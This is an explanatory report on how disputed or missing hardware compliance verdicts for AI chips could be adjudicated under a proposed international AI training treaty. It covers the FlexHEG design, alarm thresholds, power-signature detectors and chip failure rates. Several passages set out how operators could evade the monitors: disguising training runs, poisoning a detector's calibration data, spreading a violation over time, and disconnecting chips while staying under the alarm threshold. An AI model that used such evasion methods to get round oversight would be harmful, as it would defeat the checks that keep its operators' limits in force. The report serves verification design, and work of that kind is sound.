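# Adjudicating a Failed or Disputed Hardware Compliance Verdict Under an AI Treaty

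## What a chip's compliance verdict says and why it can be wrong

Treaties limiting artificial intelligence (AI) development are so far only proposals. Several focus on computing power, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, called accelerators, and only a few companies can make them. A state that accepts a limit on training will want to know that its rivals are complying, but those rivals will hesitate to open data centers that hold military and commercial secrets alongside the evidence of compliance.

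One proposed solution is to build the checking into the hardware. A small trusted processor next to the accelerator monitors how the accelerator is used and issues a compliance verdict, which is a signed statement of whether that use stayed within the agreed limits. Adjudication means deciding what happened, and what should follow, when the verdict is negative or never arrives.

### From a computation to a signed verdict

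*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one detailed public design, known as FlexHEG. It places the accelerator and its memory inside a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, so it can read the instructions and data that pass in either direction. Its design would be open source, so that rival states could each search it for backdoors. If the enclosure detects an attempt to open or probe it, it wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the chip uses to sign its claims. In a stricter version, it also destroys the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

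Trust in the verdict depends largely on the chip's private key, which should exist only inside an unbroken enclosure. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a message signed with the private key came from that chip. The same cryptography supports attestation, in which a chip sends a remote checker a signed report proving its identity and what software it runs.

What the guarantee processor measures depends on the rule. The usual candidate is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that go into training a model. Counting them on one chip is fairly easy. Counting them across a cluster is harder, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch a method:

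1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory, and the guarantee processor opens a new session with its counter at zero.
2. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log, which lists every accelerator whose work could have contributed to those data and the count for each.
3. The receiving processor merges that log with its own. Where both logs contain the same source, it keeps the higher figure.

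Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends the answer back. A single running total would reach 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000 operations. The log takes up only about 30 megabytes for a million sources. Data from outside the cluster need separate treatment because an operator could otherwise bring in the product of an earlier training run disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for such data, or imposing a delay long enough to make the disguise unattractive.

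The logs are finally reduced to a short claim, for example that a model took fewer than a stated number of FLOP to train. The technical secretariat, the treaty's expert staff, receives this claim but need not see the code, the training data, the model or even the exact FLOP count.

### Why nobody can simply look

States might accept this kind of monitoring because the verdict reveals so little about the workload, but that also leaves an investigator little to examine when a verdict is disputed. An innocent state could settle the dispute by opening the workload to inspection, but it may value keeping the workload secret more than clearing its name.

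Petrie and Aarne note that a developer who faces a false positive may not want to reveal the real workload, and suggest that the developer could instead reproduce the error on a different, compliant one. This would help show that the check can produce false positives, but not that it did so on the day in question, and a guilty operator could search for such an example too. They also discuss keeping detailed logs at the site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. That preserves the evidence but doesn't settle who may read it. A contested verdict therefore brings back the need for a trusted third party, and Petrie and colleagues proposed the hardware because the major powers have none that they would all trust with such access.

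### A bad report and a missing report

A case can start either when a working chip signs a report that its use was noncompliant or when a registered chip stops sending valid signed reports, which is a loss of attestation.

A valid signature on a report of noncompliance shows which chip sent it, provided the key is still secret, but not whether the processor measured correctly or whether the rule suited the workload. A loss of attestation shows even less. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any that fail to send it on time. But a remote inspector can't distinguish a chip that has burned out from one with a disconnected cable or one whose enclosure has wiped the key after an intrusion.

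The distinction also depends on how the treaty's drafters write the reporting duty. In the simplest version of FlexHEG, the guarantee processor issues a certificate when a chip has met its guarantee, and the owner chooses whether to show it. Neither a violating chip nor a dead one would produce a certificate, so to tell them apart the treaty has to require reports of violations too.

### Five explanations

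Either event may result from a real violation, a fault, a wrong rule or classification, or tampering by the operator or a third party.

A developer can violate the treaty without attacking the hardware. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who declares that 80 percent of a data center runs existing models and 20 percent trains new ones, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. A run that large draws power, moves data between chips and produces saved copies of the model, so it should leave evidence well beyond the chip's verdict.

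Hardware faults are routine in large clusters. As background, Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. These interruptions were not false verdicts, and no comparable record exists for guarantee processors, which nobody has deployed at scale. But they suggest that a missing report will often have an innocent cause.

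A verdict can also be wrong because of a wrong rule or classification, even when every component works as designed. The FLOP log described above is deliberately cautious and counts all work that *could* have influenced a result, so a site whose chips exchange data freely might accumulate a count well above what any single model used. Rules that depend on recognising a type of workload can also err because they rely on typical patterns rather than exact logic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative cloud settings, but found no systematic test against operators who try to evade them and no published false positive rate for detecting training from power use alone. The number of false alarms a given error rate would produce depends on how many checks are run under the treaty and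 how rare violations are.

An operator who tampers with a chip usually wants a clean verdict. Successful tampering, such as resetting a FLOP counter or secretly bridging two clusters declared separate, therefore triggers no alarm on the chip and is discovered only when another measurement contradicts the verdict. A failed attempt is more likely to end in a loss of attestation. Petrie and Aarne point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed, and they expect that a state could assign hundreds of specialists to such a task. They also think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

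A third party might tamper with a chip to harm the state using it rather than to hide a violation. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might plant a backdoor during design or manufacture to sabotage another state's accelerators, either openly at a signal or through subtle errors like those the Stuxnet malware caused in Iran's nuclear program. A third party could also make a compliant state appear to have broken the treaty, for example by setting off the enclosure's tamper response, which stops the chip from reporting.

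| Explanation | Event it would most likely produce | What it would probably leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Real violation | Signed noncompliant report | Matching power use and network traffic; saved model copies; staff who know of the project |
| Hardware or software fault | Loss of attestation; occasionally a wrong signed report | Error logs; failures that cluster by part, batch, temperature or software version; an intact enclosure |
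| Wrong rule or classification | Signed noncompliant report | The same result when the workload runs again on healthy chips; similar alarms at other sites; often a recent rule change |
| Tampering by the operator | No alarm if it succeeds; loss of attestation if it fails | Marks on the enclosure; undeclared cables or devices; measurements that contradict the signed count |
| Tampering by a third party | Either event | Traces of intrusion or altered parts; stolen keys; no prohibited workload to match the alarm |

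The traces overlap, and a capable operator can imitate some of them. Staging a hardware failure, for example, is an obvious way to hide that an enclosure was opened. Even a thousand matching reports could rest on one bad number, because each guarantee processor keeps the higher of two figures. A falsely high entry, whether from a broken counter or a forged message, would spread to every chip that later received data from that source.

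### The treaty around the verdict

Hardware of this kind needs institutions to receive its reports and act on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, November 2025), gives a detailed example. Under this draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The paper presents these numbers as best guesses. An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and a Coalition Technical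 Body would serve as the technical secretariat.

On-chip mechanisms are only one of the verification methods in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues judge that owners could probably bypass the security of current chips, so they would begin with on-site inspectors and move to remote monitoring as the technology matures. If the technical body cannot obtain sufficient assurance, the operator must power off the chips. The draft also presumes that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Responses range from added monitoring and sanctions to, as a last resort, military action against the hardware. An uncorrected error in a verdict could therefore be very dangerous.

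### Where things stand in late 2026

No treaty of this kind is in force, and the hardware is not ready. Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 hardware-level mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaty verification were also the least mature. Ansari classed FlexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but it is still far from the full design. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough. Scher and colleagues think adding mechanisms to existing chips could take one to two years if states already track where the chips are. Physical inspection, by contrast, needs no new technology.

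The United States and China have made a little diplomatic progress on AI, but none of their recent agreements limits training or provides for verification. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the two leaders agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, although neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

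Researchers on both sides are nonetheless working on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a late-November paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines how the two countries could turn governance goals into concrete claims that each can check. It also concludes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

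### An example site and the order of work

A declared data center with 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second in total. At that rate, it would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. The assumed speed per chip is roughly 40 percent of an H100's peak, which is plausible for a real workload.

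If chips at this site report a violation or stop reporting, adjudication would involve the following steps, some of which would have to run in parallel:

1. Before any case arises, the parties agree how much evidence turns a verdict into an alarm.
2. If a chip has stopped reporting, the technical secretariat establishes whether it failed, lost its connection, left the site or suffered an intrusion.
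3. If a chip has signed a noncompliant report, the secretariat compares the report with outside evidence and tests the rule that produced it.
4. Investigators look for signs that a third party staged the alarm.
5. Specialists examine the flagged chips without exposing the secrets that the chips protect.
6. The requesting state asks the host for an explanation and, if the answer does not satisfy it, for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a named site.
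7. Inspectors visit the data center under managed access, that is, under negotiated rules that let them answer the compliance question while the host shields unrelated secrets.
8. While the inquiry runs, the operator may have to switch off the suspect capacity, so that a violator cannot finish first.
9. The executive council reaches a finding, possibly over the objections of the inspected state.
10. The parties respond to the finding, repair or replace the affected hardware and bring the site back under monitoring.

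## Setting the alarm threshold

A noncompliant verdict doesn't have to open a case on its own. Most checks on computing give measurements that vary by chance, so the parties need to agree beforehand how much evidence triggers an alarm. A FLOP counter comes closest to an exact answer. Checks that recognise types of workload, or that compare a chip's verdict with its building's power draw, produce a score, and the parties must choose the score at which the technical secretariat acts.

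### What a threshold trades

Every threshold has a false alarm rate, which is the share of checks on compliant activity that raise an alarm, and a detection probability, which is the share of violations that raise one. Raising the threshold lowers both. Only a better measurement can reduce false alarms without missing more violations.

Nuclear inspectors have long faced this trade-off. At a plant that processes uranium or plutonium, they compare the recorded amount of material with the amount they can find. The figures rarely match, since every measurement contains some error. By convention, they raise an alarm when the gap exceeds two to three standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the error).

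Suppose errors follow a normal distribution and someone steals an amount equal to three standard deviations. An alarm set at two standard deviations would go off for 2.3 percent of honest accounts and detect the theft 84 percent of the time. An alarm set at three would go off for 0.13 percent of honest accounts but miss half of such thefts. Inspectors also have to know how large the errors are. If real errors are 20 percent larger than inspectors think, an alarm set at three standard deviations will produce more than four times as many false alarms as they expect.

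### How often an alarm is real

Suppose an AI treaty covers 200 declared sites and the secretariat tests each one weekly, which makes 10,400 tests a year. A false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 104 false alarms a year, or two a week. Limiting them to 20 a year, to match the MIRI draft's yearly cap on inspections, would require a rate of about 0.19 percent.

Suppose that two of the 10,400 tests cover real violations and that each has a 90 percent chance of raising an alarm. The secretariat should expect 1.8 true alarms and 20 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms would be real. At the original false-alarm rate of 1 percent, fewer than 2 percent would be real.

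Bayes' rule gives the general form. If *b* is the base rate (the share of tests that cover a real violation), *d* the detection probability and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

chance that an alarm is real = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When violations are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate of violations. With 20 violations a year instead of two, nearly half the alarms would be real, even with the same instrument and threshold. Nobody knows the base rate for a treaty that doesn't exist, so any estimate of an alarm's reliability rests partly on a guess about how often states would cheat.

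The example also assumes a good instrument, because detecting 90 percent of violations with a false alarm rate of 0.19 percent requires a violation to shift the measurement by about 4.2 standard deviations. The table shows the same 10,400 tests and two violations with a weaker instrument, on which a violation shifts the measurement by three standard deviations.

| Alarm threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms a year | Detection probability | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of missing both violations |
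|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 237 | 84% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 2.5 | 65 | 69% | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 14 | 50% | 7% | 25% |

A violation that lasts several weeks gives the secretariat more chances to detect it. Even if each test had only a 50 percent chance of detecting the violation, four weekly tests would catch it 94 percent of the time if their errors were independent. But the example site could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, before a second weekly test.

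### Daily verdicts from 100,000 chips

More frequent checks would close that gap, but they would also multiply the false alarms. If each of the site's 100,000 chips issued a verdict every day, the secretariat would receive 36.5 million verdicts a year. A false alarm rate of 1 percent would mean 1,000 false alarms a day. Keeping them to 20 a year would require a rate of at most one in about 1.8 million verdicts.

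Pooling the verdicts avoids the need for such accuracy. The secretariat counts the day's noncompliant verdicts and checks whether the total is unusual, rather than judging each chip. If the chips err independently, the count on a day without violations will average 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 31. An alarm set at roughly 1,100 would then produce a false alarm about once every three years. Unauthorised training on 1,000 chips, with 90 percent detection, would raise the count to about 1,890, far above the normal range.

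Pooling makes small violations harder to detect. A hundred noncompliant chips would add only about 89 verdicts to the daily count, and the total would stay below the alarm level on six days out of ten. At the example site's speed, those chips would take about three days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval. A pooled alarm also doesn't identify the chips responsible.

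The larger problem is the assumption that chips err independently. Chips at one site share software, cooling and workloads, and a falsely high figure in the FLOP logs can spread from chip to chip. For *n* chips, a correlation of *r* between the errors of any two multiplies the variance of the daily count of false alarms (the square of its standard deviation) by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*. With 100,000 chips, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 31 to about 1,000. The average is still 1,000 false alarms a day, but they arrive in bursts, and the extra 890 verdicts from a real violation fall within the ordinary variation. In the extreme case, one faulty update could make every chip at the site report a violation on the same morning, and the 100,000 signed reports would amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

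Correlation between chips can also help the verifier when the violation itself causes it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a power meter that the verifier owns and installs outside the operator's control. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power draw pulses regularly. The pulse grows in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, the pulse is 10,000 times as strong as with one chip, but the fluctuations are only about 100 times as large.

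### Waiting for repeated alarms

The secretariat could also wait for a second alarm before acting. If two weekly tests each have an independent false alarm rate of 1 percent, both will go off falsely only once in 10,000 pairs, and the yearly total of false alarms falls from 104 to about one. Waiting delays action by a week and lowers detection from 90 to 81 percent. But if the cause of the first false alarm is still there a week later, the second test adds almost no protection.

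Sequential tests do this more efficiently by adding up evidence as it arrives. Kimpson and colleagues divided simulated power data into five-minute windows and scored each for a training-like pulse. For each window, they calculated *p*, the share of innocent windows that scored at least as high, and multiplied a running total by 1/(2√*p*). A score that only 1 percent of innocent windows reach multiplies the total by five, while a median score cuts it by about 30 percent. The test raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, a compliant site has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever triggering an alarm, however long the verifier watches.

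Over 2,000 simulated days of compliant work, the test raised three false alarms. Two very high scores are enough to trigger an alarm, so the test can flag undisguised training in ten minutes. Disguised training took longer to detect. Against one disguise, the test flagged 68 percent of runs within an hour and all of them within six. Against the most effective disguise, it flagged 44 percent within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent after a day. The remaining 13 percent went undetected, although in small-scale training this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result. In six hours, the example site can perform almost 10^24 FLOP.

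Innocent windows shrink the running total, so under a treaty, a violation that begins after months of compliance would take a long time to push the total up to the alarm threshold. The secretariat would therefore need to restart the test regularly, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Daily restarts at 200 sites could produce up to 73 false alarms a year.

Repeating the test also doesn't help when compliant work resembles a violation, because the site would keep triggering it. Kimpson and colleagues point out that some chips' power-management circuits create a slow pulse, and that servers processing prompts in steady batches may do so too. They suggest keeping a list of known innocent pulses for each facility, but an operator who knew the list could try to disguise a violation as one of them. All their power data came from a model, so the false alarm rate at a real data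 center could differ, especially if background activity persists for weeks and makes the windows less independent.

### Using a second, different check

The secretariat can use a low first threshold to select cases for a closer look and a stricter second test to determine which become alarms. Suppose the first test detects 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent activity, and a separate check of the flagged cases detects 95 percent of the violations among them and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the innocent cases. The 104 false alarms fall to about five, overall detection is about 90 percent, and about a quarter of the remaining alarms are real. However, the secretariat must carry out about two follow-up checks a week. The two checks must also have different sources of error, because reading the same faulty counter twice would repeat the mistake.

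The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, follows a similar sequence. Its safeguards glossary (2022) defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe. Many discrepancies have innocent explanations. A large inventory difference or evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment is treated as a "possible anomaly". Even an anomaly is only an unusual condition that might result from diversion, so the agency works through several intermediate findings before it accuses a state of anything.

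The agency has also treated its error rates as planning targets. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group recommended numerical values for detection and false alarm probabilities in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements. Targets can vary with the task. The IAEA glossary gives the example of a fresh fuel check with only a 50 percent chance of detecting a gross defect. An AI treaty could likewise set a demanding target for large training runs and a looser one for minor reporting breaches.

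### An alarm that means "undeclared"

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that tested these ideas on real hardware. The operator declares what a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI accelerator, will run, and a monitor checks whether the GPU's electrical behaviour matches. Kimpson clamped a current probe to one power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared activity was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The undeclared activity included undisguised training and training disguised in five different ways.

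Kimpson fitted the detector only to recordings of declared work, so it had no examples of training to learn from. The detector scored each five-second window by how much the window differed from those recordings. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5 percent of windows exceeded in a separate set of declared recordings. An alarm required scores above the threshold in three of five consecutive, overlapping windows.

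The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows for every type of disguised training. On a test day, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with declared work, after a median delay of three seconds. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of text-generation windows and 0.1 percent of idle ones. The rule requiring three high scores removed nearly all of these, leaving one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

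For a treaty, one false alarm in 8.8 hours is still far too many. If each chip at the example site had the same rate, the secretariat would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is also very uncertain. The test day included less than half an hour of text generation, so the absence of false alarms in that time is statistically compatible with a rate as high as six an hour. Kimpson used one chip and one small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. The experiment shows that the signal exists, but setting a treaty threshold for whole clusters would require much longer recordings from them.

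Conditions also change over time. In a smaller check, using recordings from a few minutes of one day led to false flags on 11 percent of the rest of that day's run and 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends recording the declared work over several sessions.

An alarm from this monitor means that the chip was doing something its operator had not declared, but not necessarily training a model. Ordinary non-AI computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, and training scored no higher than other undeclared work. The monitor also reacted to runs that performed the computations of training but discarded every update, so no model improved. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an IAEA anomaly, which opens an investigation and may reflect a mistake or a necessary change of plan. A conventional classifier, which learns from labelled examples of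 training, gives a more specific alarm. In the same experiment, it ignored the non-AI work but raised three false alarms in half an hour of text generation.

If a treaty required operators to declare every workload, an undeclared one would break the reporting rule but would not show that the operator had broken the limit on training. The executive council would need to know which violation it was dealing with.

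### How a cheater changes the best threshold

A state that knows the threshold can decide whether and how to cheat, so the base rate is not the fixed number assumed so far. Inspection games model this choice. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) traces them to work by Melvin Dresher and notes that later versions added false alarms (Rinderle) and a value for early detection (Avenhaus and Canty). *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that these games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side does best by being unpredictable. If inspectors always came, nobody would cheat and the visits would be wasted, but if they never came, cheating would be safe. The same survey reports that Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus solved a game that included both false alarms and missed violations, with a fixed goal for detection time.

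In a simple model of deterrence, a state gains *G* from an undetected violation and loses *L* if caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the detection probability reaches *G*/(*G* + *L*). A 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter if the loss is four times the gain, but 90 percent is needed if the gain is nine times the loss. A verifier who mainly wants to deter should choose the highest alarm threshold that still achieves the required probability, since that gives the fewest false alarms. The threshold therefore depends on what the state stands to gain or lose, and deterring a state that expects a decisive advantage from advanced AI would require a very sensitive alarm.

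False alarms also weaken deterrence if the council punishes every alarm. A compliant state then risks the same penalty as a violator, so its incentive to comply depends on how far the detection probability exceeds the false alarm rate. This is one reason to investigate before responding. If deterrence works so well that nobody cheats, every alarm is false, so a long run of false alarms is compatible with an effective treaty.

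The inspected state can also influence the threshold. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers inspectors who monitor a reactor by detecting antineutrinos, subatomic particles emitted by its fuel, and who must keep false alarms below 5 percent. The inspected state can exploit this cap by choosing a physical arrangement that forces the inspectors to raise the threshold, which lowers their chance of detecting a diversion. The paper addresses this by planning for the arrangement that is worst for the inspectors. A data center operator could try something similar by declaring unusually erratic workloads, so a treaty that caps false alarms should also set a minimum detection probability.

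A cheater could also exploit calibration. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of declared work that set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training entirely. It raised no additional alarms on declared work, so nothing looked wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the calibration and later test the monitor with known examples of prohibited work. Those examples need to resemble what a cheater would do, because the corrupted monitor still caught almost all openly run training.

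A cheater may also spread a violation over time. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent "protracted diversion", in which someone removes many small amounts instead of one large one. If the earlier theft of three standard deviations is divided equally among 12 accounting periods, the chance that an alarm set at two standard deviations detects it in any one period falls from 84 percent to 4 percent, barely above the 2.3 percent false alarm rate for an honest plant. Thresholds for single events therefore need to be combined with limits on the cumulative total.

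### When false alarms become routine

An inspector who has seen many alarms turn out to have innocent explanations will reasonably expect the same of the next one. With 104 false alarms and two real violations a year, an inspector who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 98 percent of the time but would miss both violations.

Detection depends as much on how the secretariat investigates alarms as on the instrument. If it properly investigates only half of them, a 90 percent detection probability falls to 45 percent. Staff may also in effect raise the threshold without the parties' agreement, by waiting for a second alarm or accepting a standard excuse.

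There is no record yet of how a compute treaty's inspectors would behave. Kimpson describes the extreme case. When the reference recordings omitted idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, and Kimpson calls such a monitor "useless". That fault was obvious and an engineer could fix it, but a low, steady rate of false alarms is harder to recognise as a fault. The parties could limit the danger by matching the expected number of alarms to the number of cases the secretariat can investigate, and by occasionally inserting known test cases to see whether staff respond.

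### Three inspections or seven

Even with perfect statistics, the parties would have to decide how much uncertainty they can tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

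In the early 1960s, the United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace this number to a plan to sample 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later considered eight to ten inspections enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. By February 1963, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States was asking for seven, while the Soviets suggested they might accept two or three.

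The original plan implies about 100 unidentified events a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, seven visits would give a 7 percent chance of examining any one secret test, and three visits a 3 percent chance. For a series of five tests, the chance of examining at least one would be about 31 percent with seven visits and 14 percent with three. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but neither quota came close to guaranteeing that they would examine a secret test. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each quota represented a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Under Eisenhower, American officials had rejected a purely political quota and insisted on one based on scientific facts. Those facts were in dispute, and Burr and Montford note that new American data had wrongly suggested that earthquakes and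 explosions were harder to tell apart than experts had thought.

The two sides also feared different things. Khrushchev considered more than three inspections a year to be spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered Soviet weakness. In Washington, conservative Republican senators wanted an ironclad system. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted some risk of cheating because he thought a world without a test ban would be more dangerous. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, where closer monitoring exposes more secrets and domestic opponents can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more monitoring.

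In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. Three weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Underground tests, for which Washington had wanted inspectors, remained legal.

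## Handling a chip that stops reporting

An alarm threshold is useful only while chips are reporting. When a chip stops, the technical secretariat has to decide what to assume until it learns more. If the treaty excuses missing reports, a violator can disconnect the chips it wants to misuse and claim they are broken. But if it counts every missing report as a violation, owners will be accused whenever a chip burns out.

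Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government lets some of its chips go missing, moves them to a secret data center and can plausibly deny it. The denial is plausible only because some chips really do get lost, so Aarne and Petrie think reducing innocent losses could largely solve the problem. The parties therefore need to know how many chips stop reporting for innocent reasons before they can decide how to treat the rest.

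### Innocent causes

A chip may stop reporting because the accelerator or its memory fails, or because its server loses power or its network link. The guarantee processor is a separate device, so it may keep working through some accelerator faults and could report them if it still has power. A server failure usually cuts off every chip inside, often eight. Repairs can also interrupt reporting, because opening a secure enclosure to replace one accelerator would break attestation for every accelerator inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the operator can leave a few failed ones in place and keep the enclosure shut.

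The monitoring system itself can also cause a chip to stop reporting. Aarne and Petrie propose that firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, should expire after a fixed period, such as three months, so that every chip stays on the current rules. A chip that misses an update, or on which the update fails, could then stop producing valid reports. In their basic design, a group of major states must all sign each new version, so a dispute among them could stop every chip from reporting on the same day. A majority of the group could prevent this by extending the old version's expiry date. However, the MIRI draft's initial executive council has only two members, so a majority would require both, and either could still let the firmware expire.

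Honest reports would fail the secretariat's check if the chip's certificate, the signed file that vouches for its key, had expired, or if the secretariat's own servers were down. Neither problem has to leave a permanent gap in the records. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have enough memory for months of logs, so a chip that kept running during an outage could deliver its signed records afterwards. Retirement is the easiest cause to handle, because the operator can announce it in advance.

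### Failure rates in large fleets

The closest available evidence comes from failures in AI clusters. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training run. Lablup itself studied a newer cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips, which had 17 failures in 55 days.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) gives failure figures for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips and estimates the failure rate for 100,000. *MCCL* (2026) covers only the links between chips and network switches. Even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would probably have its first link failure within half an hour.

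Permanent losses are much rarer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. The table scales each figure to the example site's 100,000 chips, assuming eight chips per server and one network link per chip.

| Record | What it counts | Equivalent at the example site |
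|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training, 2024 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 47 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 chips | 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers | 29 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate for 100,000 chips | One failure every 18 minutes | 80 a day |
| Lablup, 504 chips | 17 failures in 55 days | 61 a day |
| *MCCL*, network links only | One failure per link every five years | 55 a day |
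| Avellar and Grunewald, 1,056 chips | 0.45 percent of chips replaced a year | 1.2 a day |

Many interruptions to a training job would not stop a chip from reporting. Faults in the accelerators' main memory accounted for 155 of the 678 interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' log, more than any other category, and a guarantee processor might keep working through those. Host maintenance (42), reboots (38) and faulty network switches or cables (36) would be more likely to stop a chip's reports.

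The failure rate also varies with the age of the hardware and the skill of its operators. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on newly introduced accelerators. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers cut their cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by fixing recurring faults. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of the failures required repair by the vendor. A single treaty-wide rate would therefore be too strict for some sites and too generous for others. The parties would do better to set an expected rate for each chip model and age, and revise it as records accumulate.

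### How many silent servers are suspicious

Suppose the example site has the Llama 3 rate of 47 incidents a day, and each one silences a server with eight chips. About 376 chips would then fall silent on an average day, most of them temporarily. If the incidents are independent and their average rate, λ, is steady, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* incidents in a day:

chance of *k* incidents = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

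The standard deviation is the square root of λ, or about seven. With an average of 47, a day with 70 or more silent servers would occur by chance about once in 1,000 days. Across the 200 sites assumed earlier, that rate would produce about 73 false alarms a year. To limit them to 20 a year, the secretariat would have to raise the example site's threshold from 70 servers to 73.

The result depends heavily on the assumed average. Only four of Lablup's 17 failures would clearly have stopped a chip from reporting. In two of them an accelerator dropped off its server, and in the other two a whole machine became unreachable. At that rate, the example site would have about 14 incidents a day, and the one-in-1,000 threshold would be 28. If the secretariat kept the threshold at 70, then on an average day a violator could disconnect about 55 more servers, with 440 chips, without setting off the alarm.

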